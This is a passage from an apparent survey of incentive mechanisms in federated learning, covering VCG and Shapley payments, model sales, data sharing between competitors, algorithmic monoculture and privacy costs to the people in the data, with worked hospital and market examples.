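Suppose three equally weighted hospitals have records that average 0, 0 and 3 days above some national figure. Each hospital's loss is the squared distance between the shared estimate and its own average. With honest updates, the shared estimate is 1 and the losses are 1, 1 and 4. If the third hospital multiplies its updates by 4, its weight rises from a third to two thirds and the estimate moves to 2. Its own loss falls from 4 to 1, while the loss of each of the other two rises from 1 to 4.

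Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the inflating agent's risk by putting the new weights into their bound for ordinary federated learning. The two bounds coincide at $\gamma = 1$, and the new one approaches the bound for local training as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. An agent that tampers can therefore do about as well as one that leaves, and often better, because it can also choose any $\gamma$ in between. Tampering hurts the other agents more than leaving does, since they have to use the tampered model.

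For averages, the third hospital could get the same benefit without harming the others. It could accept the honest estimate of 1, combine it equally with its own average of 3, and use the result, 2, only for its own patients. Agents who are allowed to tailor the shared model afterwards have much less reason to distort it.

### Charging agents for the loss they cause

If every agent must use the same model, payments can discourage inflation. The classic solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. In the notation used so far, agent $k$ pays

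$$\frac{1}{p_k}\left[\sum_{j\neq k} p_j F_j(w^o) - \min_w \sum_{j\neq k} p_j F_j(w)\right]$$

The first sum is the others' loss under the shared model $w^o$, and the second is their loss under the model they would have chosen without agent $k$. Without the third hospital, the other two would use an estimate of 0 and have no loss. With it, they lose 1 each, so the third hospital pays 2. Without the first hospital, the other two would use 1.5 and lose 4.5 in total. With it, they lose 5 in total, so the first hospital pays 0.5.

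| Hospital's average | Loss under the shared model | Payment | Overall cost | Loss under the others' model | Loss when training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

The payment makes each hospital bear the whole group's loss, minus an amount it cannot influence. If the third hospital inflated its updates, its own loss would still fall from 4 to 1, but its payment would rise from 2 to 8, so its loss plus payment would be 9 instead of 6. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Roberts that, under mild conditions, only variants of VCG make honesty the best strategy.

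The server is left with 3 it doesn't need. It can't refund the money equally, because each hospital's refund would depend partly on its own updates, and honesty might no longer be the hospital's best choice.

### Better off than what?

The standard VCG guarantee is that an agent does at least as well as if the others had decided without it. The guarantee holds for the third hospital, whose overall cost is 6 rather than 9. That comparison is right for a decision that binds everyone, such as where to build a road, but a hospital that leaves a federation does not have to use the others' model. It can train alone, with a loss of 0 on its own records.

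Losses measured on an agent's own records make local training look better than it is. Expected errors give a fairer comparison, and Zhang and colleagues use local training as the outside option in their participation guarantee. The idea behind the guarantee is sound. Under VCG, an agent's overall cost is the total loss when everyone joins, minus the others' total loss when they train without that agent. If the total loss is lower when everyone joins than when agent $k$ trains alone and the rest train together, agent $k$'s overall cost must be lower than its loss from training alone.

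However, the guarantee compares upper bounds on risk rather than the risks themselves. Its bound for local training also includes terms for noise and mismatch among the other agents, even though these don't affect an agent that trains alone.

A second difficulty is that the mechanism computes payments from training records. The others' own model is by definition the one that fits their records best, so a newcomer always appears to harm them, even when its data make their estimate more accurate. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, where $K$ hospitals with $n$ records each share an average, the expected payment works out at

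$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\mu_e}{n}\right)$$

For three hospitals with 5 records each, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before, this is 1. Each hospital's error falls from 2 to 1.33, but its overall cost is 2.33, so it would rather train alone. Adding the payment to the shared error shows that hospitals gain from joining only if

$$n < \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma^2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{K}\right)$$

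Sharing is efficient when each hospital has up to 10 records, whatever the size of the group. With these payments, two hospitals would never join, and three would join only if they had fewer than 3.3 records each. The limit rises to 8 records for ten hospitals and 9.8 for a hundred. The payments therefore matter most in small consortia, the kind hospitals tend to form.

The server could instead compute payments from fresh records. In the example with 5 records each, a hospital's presence lowers the error of each of the other two from 1.5 to 1.33, so it would *receive* 0.33 and its overall cost would be 1. All three would join, but the server would need outside money to cover the payments, which total 1. Payments based on training records balance the budget but discourage the hospitals from joining.

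### How the server approximates the payments

An exact VCG scheme for $K$ agents requires training $K+1$ models, the shared one plus one that leaves out each agent in turn. It also requires the agents' losses, which they may not want to reveal. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with a two-phase algorithm.

The first phase is ordinary federated training. In the second, for each agent in turn, the server starts from the finished shared model and continues training without that agent. After each step, it multiplies the others' combined gradient by the distance the model has moved to estimate how much their loss has fallen. The sum of these estimates over all steps is the excluded agent's payment. The server receives only gradients in both phases.

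For the third hospital, retraining starts at 1 and moves towards 0. If each step covers half the remaining distance, the payment comes to 2.67 instead of the exact 2. If each step covers a tenth, it comes to 2.11. Longer steps overstate the payment more because the approximation uses the gradient at the start of each step, and the gradient shrinks along the way.

Retraining is quick in a large federation because removing one of $K$ equally weighted agents moves the best model by a distance of at most order $1/K$. The number of rounds in the first phase grows with the logarithm of $K$, and the total number in the second phase does not increase as agents join. With enough agents, the server can skip the second phase because every payment is close to zero.

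Honesty is only approximately an agent's best strategy under this algorithm. If each agent holds $n$ records and training runs long enough, the algorithm guarantees that an agent can gain at most about $2c_1/n$ by cheating, plus a small error in the payments. That is about twice the bound on the excess risk of local training, $c_1/n$. With $c_1 = 10$ and 50 records each, the guarantee still allows an agent to gain up to about 0.4 by cheating, on a scale where losses lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee becomes strong when agents have many records, but they then have the least need of one another's data.

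Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that applies differential privacy to both the gradients and the payments. To save computation, the server divides the agents into random clusters and retrains the model once without each cluster, so the number of extra models grows with the square root of $K$. Stronger privacy makes the payments less accurate. In tests with ten agents, four clusters were enough to keep the payment errors fairly small.

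### A mechanism that assumes its own efficiency

The participation guarantee depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that the full group has a lower risk bound than any division of the agents into smaller groups. The mechanism finds the best model for the full group and discourages agents from distorting it, but it doesn't compare that model with separate training or with smaller groups. "Efficiency" here therefore means only that no other *shared* model would have a lower total risk.

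They argue that the assumption can hold when the average number of records per agent is much smaller than the number of agents. The hospital example does not support this. A thousand hospitals with 25 records each would easily meet the condition, but each has more than the threshold of 10 records, and a shared model would give each an error of about 1, compared with 0.4 from training alone.

Local training did overtake the mechanism in their own experiment with handwritten digits. Testing both kinds of model first would guard against this, but the participants would report those results too, and they have a stake in the outcome. For example, a hospital that badly wants the federation could claim that its local model is terrible.

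### Paying for data by Shapley value or by price

VCG payments take the agents' records as given. If agents also decide how much data to collect, payments have to affect that decision too. Alkarmi and colleagues compare two mechanisms for this case. Agent $i$ supplies an amount $s_i$ of data at a cost of $\gamma_i$ per unit, and its accuracy is

$$a_i = 1 - \xi_i^{-\beta}, \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$$

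The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how useful agent $j$'s data are to agent $i$, and each agent's own data have a weight of 1. A higher $\beta$, up to a maximum of 1, makes accuracy rise faster with data. In both mechanisms, the agents pay one another, and the payments add up to zero.

The first mechanism uses the *Shapley value*, $\varphi_i$. If agents join one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it raises everyone's total accuracy when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. The payment $\varphi_i - a_i$ raises or lowers the agent's benefit to equal this value. *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule so that agents get back what they add, a form of fairness called reciprocity. Agents can reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their contributions in response to what the others supply.

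The second is the *externality mechanism*, adapted from the theory of public goods. It refunds an agent's cost and charges it for all the useful data it has access to, its own included. The price per unit is what one more unit would be worth to that agent:

$$p_i = \gamma_i s_i - \beta\,\xi_i^{-\beta-1}(\xi_i - 1)$$

Suppose three identical hospitals can collect data at a cost of 0.03 per batch, with $\beta = 1$ and every batch equally useful to all three. A hospital's utility is its accuracy minus its costs, plus any payment it receives.

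| Arrangement | Batches in total | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All train alone | 14.3, none shared | 0.827 | 0.684 |
| Shared model, no payments | 4.8 | 0.827 | 0.779 |
| Shapley payments | 17.7 | 0.946 | 0.770 |
| Externality mechanism | 9.0 | 0.900 | 0.810 |

The hospitals are identical, so no money changes hands in either equilibrium. The rules affect incentives by changing what a hospital would gain or lose by supplying a different amount.

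The Shapley rule leads the hospitals to collect almost twice as much data as they should. At the best total of 9 batches, another batch is worth 0.03 to the three hospitals together, exactly its cost. But the Shapley value averages the batch's worth over every order in which the hospitals could join. The batch is worth 0.19 if its owner joins first, 0.06 if second and 0.03 if third, because data are scarcer when fewer hospitals have joined. The average of 0.09 exceeds the cost, so each hospital keeps collecting. In this example, the waste is so large that the hospitals would have done slightly better without payments.

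Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the Shapley rule never maximises total welfare when every agent supplies some data but less than it could, and no agent's data harm another. In their calculations, the waste is greatest at high values of $\beta$ and almost disappears at low ones, so the example is a bad case.

### Who would rather train alone?

If the agents' data and costs are alike, both mechanisms leave every agent at least as well off as training alone. When they differ, the externality mechanism still does, provided that no agent's data harm another's model. An agent training alone collects data until the next unit is worth only what it costs. In the federation, the agent has access to at least as much useful data, so the next unit is worth less to it, and it pays that lower value for every unit. In the example, a hospital pays 0.03 per batch for 4.8 batches when it trains alone, and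 0.01 per batch for 9 batches in the federation.

Under the Shapley rule, a hospital can still be better off training alone. Suppose three hospitals each supply 4 batches of data. Hospital A's data are useful only to itself, while the other two hospitals' data are also useful to A. Training alone, A would reach an accuracy of 0.8. In the federation, its Shapley value is 0.31, because in most joining orders the others' data have already raised A's accuracy before A joins, and the rule credits them with that increase. A would therefore do better alone, even though its presence doesn't harm the others.

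The externality mechanism pays agents little for cheap but valuable records, because it refunds what the data cost rather than what they are worth to others. Alkarmi and colleagues measure this by dividing each agent's benefit by its Shapley value and taking the lowest ratio. The Shapley rule always scores 1. The externality mechanism also scores 1 when the agents are identical, but it scored 0.801 and 0.678 in two cases where some agents' data were more useful than others'. In the second case, one agent received 3.375 times its Shapley value. That case includes an agent whose data slightly harm another, so the participation guarantee does not cover it.

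A ratio below 1 seems acceptable in exchange for higher welfare if the agent still does better than it would alone. But agents might disagree, particularly if a competitor gains the most.

Alkarmi and colleagues also tested both mechanisms in real training, with three agents who each held 400 images of handwritten digits, split evenly across the ten digits. When each image cost 0.001, all three agents took part under both mechanisms and the results were similar. At 0.01, some agents preferred to leave under the Shapley mechanism, and the externality mechanism produced higher welfare despite slightly lower accuracy.

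The departures are surprising because the agents had similar data and, in theory, none should want to leave. A likely reason is that the agents had not settled into an equilibrium. Their contributions kept changing during the experiment, and a real network's accuracy need not follow the smooth curve assumed in the theory.

### Agents whose data harm others

A good mechanism should not reward an agent for making everyone else's model worse. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, under the externality mechanism, an agent does better by joining than by training alone exactly when a little more of its data would help the others on balance. An agent whose data would hurt the others has to pay for the harm and prefers to train alone.

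The Shapley rule gives a different condition for staying. In an example with four agents, three found one another's data fully useful, while the fourth agent's effect on them varied from harmful to helpful. If the three slightly harmed the fourth, the rule compensated it, and the fourth stayed even when it mildly harmed them. If the three helped the fourth, the rule charged it, and it stayed only if it helped them by more than a certain amount.

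The result for the externality mechanism covers only cases in which every agent contributes something under the best arrangement. It doesn't cover cases in which an agent receives the model without contributing, which may often be better for an agent with unusual data.

### Selling the model to agents who do not train

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so withholding it from agents who did not help to train it is wasteful. *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lets each agent join the training, buy the finished model or do without. The buyers' payments fund rewards for those who train. Welfare is highest when everyone has the model but only agents whose data are worth the cost take part in training.

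At that point, the payments split the training costs equally among all agents, whether they train or buy. Suppose a model is worth 2 to each of ten hospitals, and two of them can train it at a cost of 4 each. Without sales, the two would spend 8 for a combined benefit of 4, so nobody trains. With sales, the other eight pay 0.8 each and each trainer receives 3.2, so every hospital gains 1.2 after costs.

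In experiments with 20 small computers, total welfare was 148.86% higher than the best possible without sales on handwritten digits and 300% higher on photographs. In a 2026 extension, Li and colleagues add a minimum standard for model accuracy and report improvements of up to 352.42%. Agents' payments cover all the rewards as long as total welfare is positive. If meeting the standard means training a model that costs more than it is worth, someone else has to cover the shortfall.

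Most of this improvement comes from letting more agents use the model. Allowing sales cannot lower the maximum welfare, because each buyer adds the model's value to the total without adding to training costs. The percentages also depend on an assumed formula for how much accuracy is worth.

The scheme has a larger problem when applied to hospitals: it assumes that an agent that neither trains nor buys gets nothing, although a hospital could train on its own records. In the example, a hospital that could gain 1.3 by training alone would stay out.

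The scheme also assumes that a buyer gets as much from the model as a participant that helped train it. Its error formula for $K$ participants with $n$ records each has the same form as Donahue and Kleinberg's for equal hospitals, which describes a *member* of the group. A buyer's own data are not in the average, so the model fits the buyer less well. A hospital that trains a model alone on 25 records has an expected error of 0.4. Another hospital that buys this model has an expected error of 2.4 (0.4 from noise and 2 from the difference between the two hospitals' true means). If the buyer also has 25 records, it would do far better training its own model.

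### What the server has to know

Payments can only be as good as the information behind them, and the mechanisms differ in what they require.

| Mechanism | What the server has to know or observe | What the result takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | All agents' gradients, with and without each agent | The full group is efficient |
| Shapley payments | Each agent's accuracy with the data of every possible group | The server can verify how much data each agent supplies |
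| Externality mechanism | Proposed contributions and prices from every agent | Agents know how useful one another's data are |
| Sale of the model | Each type's costs and data size, the value of accuracy, and how noisy and how different the data are | Agents do not misstate their costs |

The Shapley rule does not require the server to know costs, but evaluating every possible group is impractical in a large federation. The externality mechanism avoids these evaluations by having agents exchange messages in which each proposes how much everyone should supply and at what price. The rules prevent any agent from influencing the prices it faces. In equilibrium, the proposals lead to the best contributions, but Alkarmi and colleagues leave open how agents would get there. In their model-based calculations, they computed the best contributions directly, with full knowledge of every agent's costs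 and weights.

Selling the model is the easiest scheme to cheat. It refunds trainers' costs, as the pay-what-you-contribute rule does, so a trainer gains by overstating its costs. If one of the two trainers in the example claimed a cost of 5 instead of 4, its reward would rise from 3.2 to 4.1 and its true gain from 1.2 to 2.1. The other nine hospitals would each lose 0.1, which may be too little to make any of them demand an audit.

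## Can a more accurate shared model still lower welfare in the wider market?

A shared model that improves a taxi company's forecasts can still cost the company money if it also improves those of a rival in the same city, because the two compete for passengers. Hospitals in different cities don't have this problem, since they can all use a better model without taking anything from each other. To count customers as well as firms, economists add the firms' profits to the *consumer surplus*, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. "Welfare" below means this sum unless stated otherwise.

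### Why the firm with more data refuses

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models two firms that use data to lower the cost of serving a customer, for example by scheduling drivers better. Each firm then decides how much to sell, anticipating the other's choice, and prices fall as the two sell more (Cournot competition). The firms share their data only if both expect a higher profit. The model assumes that all the data come from one distribution but does not depend on how the firms train, so it applies directly to federated learning.

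If firm $i$ has a unit cost of $c_i$ and its rival a unit cost of $c_j$, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{2-\gamma-2c_i+\gamma c_j}{4-\gamma^2}$$

and earns a profit of $q_i^2$. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for the other's, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.8$, and that unit costs are $0.1 + 0.4/n$ for a firm with $n$ batches of data. One firm has 4 batches and the other has 1. The figures below are calculations from the model, not market data.

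| | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit costs | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.18 each |
| Profit of the data-rich firm | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| Profit of the data-poor firm | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Welfare | 0.239 | 0.326 |

Sharing would raise welfare by 36%, but the data-rich firm would lose a third of its profit, so it refuses. It would agree only if

$$(2-\gamma)(c_i - c_{\text{shared}}) > \gamma(c_j - c_i)$$

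The left-hand side reflects the firm's own cost saving, and the right-hand side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. Here the two sides are 0.024 and 0.24.

With this cost formula, the data-rich firm agrees to share only if its rival has at least $\sqrt{\gamma/2}$ times as much data as it does, which is 63% in the example. This threshold rises to 77% if the firms compete by setting prices, which is fiercer competition. It falls to about 58% if the task is harder to learn, so that the avoidable cost is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If the firms' true means differ, sharing is less valuable, but the threshold stays the same because both firms' savings fall by the same percentage. This holds at least when each firm mixes the two datasets in the best proportion for itself.

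Other assumptions about demand can rule out sharing altogether. If customers spend a fixed amount on the two products combined, profits depend only on the ratio of the firms' costs. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that in this case the firm with more data never gains from sharing.

In the example, the firms' joint profit rises from 0.139 to 0.172, so the data-poor firm could pay its rival 0.05 and leave both better off. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) studies such compensation in federated learning. Firms in the study choose how much synthetic data to generate for the shared model, knowing that the data will also help their competitors. In experiments with three image collections, stronger competition led firms to generate less data and lowered their combined utility. Higher compensation raised both, though by amounts that varied between tasks. Combined utility covers only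 the firms, so it does not show whether their customers gained.

### What sharing does to customers

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that full sharing raises welfare under Cournot competition if the firms' unit costs differ by at most $\gamma/6$. In the example, $\gamma/6$ is 0.133 and the costs differ by 0.3, so the proof does not apply.

The condition is stricter than necessary. If the stronger firm's cost is held fixed, welfare plotted against the weaker firm's cost is a parabola that opens upwards, so welfare is highest at one end of the range, either where the costs are equal or where the weaker firm is about to stop selling. For substitutes, welfare is always higher where the costs are equal, and lowering both costs together raises it further. Full sharing therefore raises welfare whenever both firms were already selling something. Customers also gain, because a lower cost at either firm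 increases consumer surplus.

However, sharing a little data can lower total welfare. Suppose the data-rich firm's cost stays at 0.2, and it gives its rival a little data, which lowers the rival's cost from 0.65 to 0.60. Customers gain slightly, but total welfare falls from 0.238 to 0.236 because the rival takes sales from the data-rich firm, which can serve the same customers at a third of the cost.

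A shared model can also raise or lower prices. *Technical Report* (2024) describes a market in which an established company and a newcomer can train together and then compete on price. A company's best price never falls when its own service improves and never rises when its rival's service improves. A shared model that improves both services therefore has opposing effects on each company's price.

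### Sharing just enough to keep the lead

Firms that cannot agree to share everything may still share some of their data. In the taxi example, under the standard model of bargaining, the data-poor firm hands over all its data and gets about 2% of its rival's data in return. Profits rise to 0.131 and 0.014. Welfare rises to 0.253, but this increase is only about a sixth of the gain from full sharing.

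*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a similar deal using a different model. Prices are fixed, and firms compete on the quality of their predictions, as hotel booking sites do. A firm's profit is its market share times its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. More precise firms also attract more visitors. The contract gives the firm with the most data all the other firms' data, and gives the others just enough to raise their precision by the same percentage.

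Suppose a firm with $n$ batches of data has precision $n/(n+1)$, market shares are proportional to precision, and two firms again have 4 batches and 1 batch. Their precision is 80% and 50%. Using all 5 batches raises the larger firm's precision to 83.3%, a relative increase of 4.2%. To keep market shares the same, the smaller firm's precision must rise by the same proportion, to 52.1%, so it gets 0.087 batches, or about 2% of its rival's data. Both profits then rise by 4.2%. Full sharing would instead cut the larger firm's profit by 15%.

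Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel searches from Expedia, with 20,000 bookings split unevenly among 2 to 10 simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. They define social welfare as the sum of profits, but customers in this model also benefit from better offers. In the two-firm example, the chance that a customer accepts the offer they see rises from 68% to 71%, and it would be 83% under full sharing.

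The contract requires firms to exchange actual records in exact amounts. Ordinary federated training gives everyone the same model, which is equivalent to full sharing. A server could imitate the contract by giving the smaller firm a deliberately weaker model, as accuracy shaping does to discourage free-riding. Customers would then get worse predictions than the firms could provide at no extra cost.

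### When firms use data to set prices

A firm can also use data to work out how much it can charge each customer. *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2022) models two firms at opposite ends of a line, with customers spread evenly between them. Other things being equal, customers prefer the nearer firm. A firm can make a personal offer to any customer whose location it knows, while its other customers pay the list price.

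Suppose each firm knows where half the customers are, and that travelling the length of the line costs a customer 64 cents. A customer's total cost is the price plus the cost of travel. The model then gives the following averages.

| Each firm tells its rival about | Profit per customer | Total cost to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| No customers | 44 | 64 |
| All the customers it knows | 32 | 48 |
| Those between 1/4 and 3/8 of the way along from the rival | 46 | 63 |
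| Those between 1/8 and 1/2 of the way along from the rival | 55 | 71 |

Without sharing, each firm uses personal offers to win some customers who live closer to its rival. If the firms share everything, they compete for every customer individually, which benefits customers but reduces profits. In the third row, each firm gives up only some customers who live closer to its rival. Those customers save on travel and pay less in total, nobody pays more, and both firms earn more.

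In the last row, selective sharing benefits only the firms. Once a firm can make personal offers to most of the customers near it, it no longer needs a low list price to attract them. It raises its list price from 32 to 48 cents, which allows its rival to charge more too. Selective sharing can also benefit customers, depending on which of them it covers, but the firms would choose the last row if the decision were theirs.

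This result applies to federated learning only by analogy, because the firms exchange facts about individual customers and do not train a model. A shared model that predicted what each customer would pay could have a similar effect.

### Better predictions, worse service

In the markets above, sharing often fails even though it would raise welfare. But firms can also adopt better models and leave their customers worse off. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies that compete for users. Each user needs a "yes" or "no" answer and picks a company that gives the right one, choosing at random if several do.

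At first the companies know only that 60% of users need a "yes", not which ones. The most accurate single model says "yes" to everyone and is wrong for 40%. If all three companies used it, each would get a third of the users. One of them can do better by saying "no" to everyone, which wins it 40%. The other two share the remaining 60%, and neither gains by switching. Every user then gets the right answer from one of the companies.

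Better data then reveal two groups of equal size. In the first, 60% need a "no", and in the second, 80% need a "yes". The best single model is now wrong for only 30% of users. In the first group, one company still serves the minority, because 40% of the group is more than the third it would get by giving the same answer as the other two. In the second, the minority is only 20%, so all three companies say "yes" and each takes a third of the group. That minority, 10% of all users, can't get the right answer from any company.

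In general, at least one company serves a minority that makes up more than $1/m$ of the group, where $m$ is the number of companies. With six companies, at least one would serve the 20% minority too. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with real photographs. With five or eight companies, users were better off when all the companies built on AlexNet, an older image model, than on the more accurate ResNet50, but with three or four companies, ResNet50 was better for users.

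The example depends on users being able to tell which company is right for them, perhaps by trying several. This is plausible for music recommendations but much less so for medical diagnoses. The example also leaves out prices and assumes that companies care only about how many users they win.

The companies in this model share the same information about users but build their own predictors. Firms that train a base model together and then adapt it separately are in a similar position, so the mechanism could arise in federated learning. If the firms had to use one shared model unchanged, the harm would be greater, because all three would give the same answers and 30% of users would get a wrong one even with the better data.

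*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about competition. It finds that the share of users for whom at least one firm is accurate rises quickly as firms compete and reaches its maximum with only a few firms. The two results are compatible, because more competitors can help users even if giving every firm a better model does not.

### Two employers, one ranking

A shared model can also reduce the value the firms themselves get. In Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

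Suppose there are three candidates and only one is worth much. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. The table gives the chance that a firm hires the best candidate, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that the paper also uses.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
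|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their own evaluators. When the rankings are independent, the second firm may still notice the best candidate if the first overlooks them, but an algorithm that ranks this candidate last does so for both firms.

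The loss is small here and in the paper's own examples. It was about 4% in an example with two firms, and in another with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, another common model of ranking errors, using the same ranking does no harm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice the total in any equilibrium, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof assumes that no hire has a negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source is badly biased, the loss can be much larger. The total leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects for the same reason.

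In both papers, the firms get the common ranking from outside rather than training it together. But the mechanism depends only on the firms using the same ranking, so it also applies to federated learning if the members compete for the same people. Two banks that lend in the same city could be affected, while lenders in different states would rarely see the same applicant. Tailoring the shared model to each member would restore some independence, a benefit that the members' individual error rates don't measure.

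### Costs for the people in the data

A shared model can also harm patients and borrowers by revealing something about them, and the agents' errors and payments don't include this harm. Three hospitals with 5 records each reduce their total error from 6 to 4 by training together. Suppose the exchange of updates exposes each of their 15 patients to a privacy risk equivalent to 0.15 in error. The patients' total loss is 2.25, which exceeds the hospitals' gain of 2. Training together is individually rational and socially efficient among the hospitals, but it lowers total welfare once the patients' losses are included.

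The harm can extend to people whose records nobody used. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) describes two earlier studies of this effect. In one, by Acemoglu and colleagues, data about one person reveal something about similar people, which reduces their privacy too. In the other, by Bergemann and colleagues, one person's data help a firm charge other people more. A patient's consent therefore does not cover everyone the data affect.

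Liang and Madsen study a different side effect, which is how people change their behavior when a company uses others' records to judge them. Suppose an insurer predicts a driver's future accidents from past ones, and ability and luck contribute equally to a driving record. If the insurer looks only at this driver, the driver's own record has a weight of 1/2 in the prediction. If it also has the record of a second driver with the same ability, the weight falls to 1/3, and the first driver gains less from driving carefully. If the two drivers instead had the same luck, such as bad weather on the same roads, comparing them helps the insurer separate luck from ability, so the weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the first driver gains more from driving carefully.

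When a single company sets the terms, linking people of similar ability lowers welfare in this model, while linking people in similar circumstances raises it. When several companies compete for customers, sharing data between them makes customers better off in both cases, because the companies have to offer better terms. This is an argument for sharing data across an industry, but the calculation does not include any value customers place on privacy.

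Stronger privacy protection can shift the cost back to the agents, as differential privacy did for many users in the Reddit experiment.
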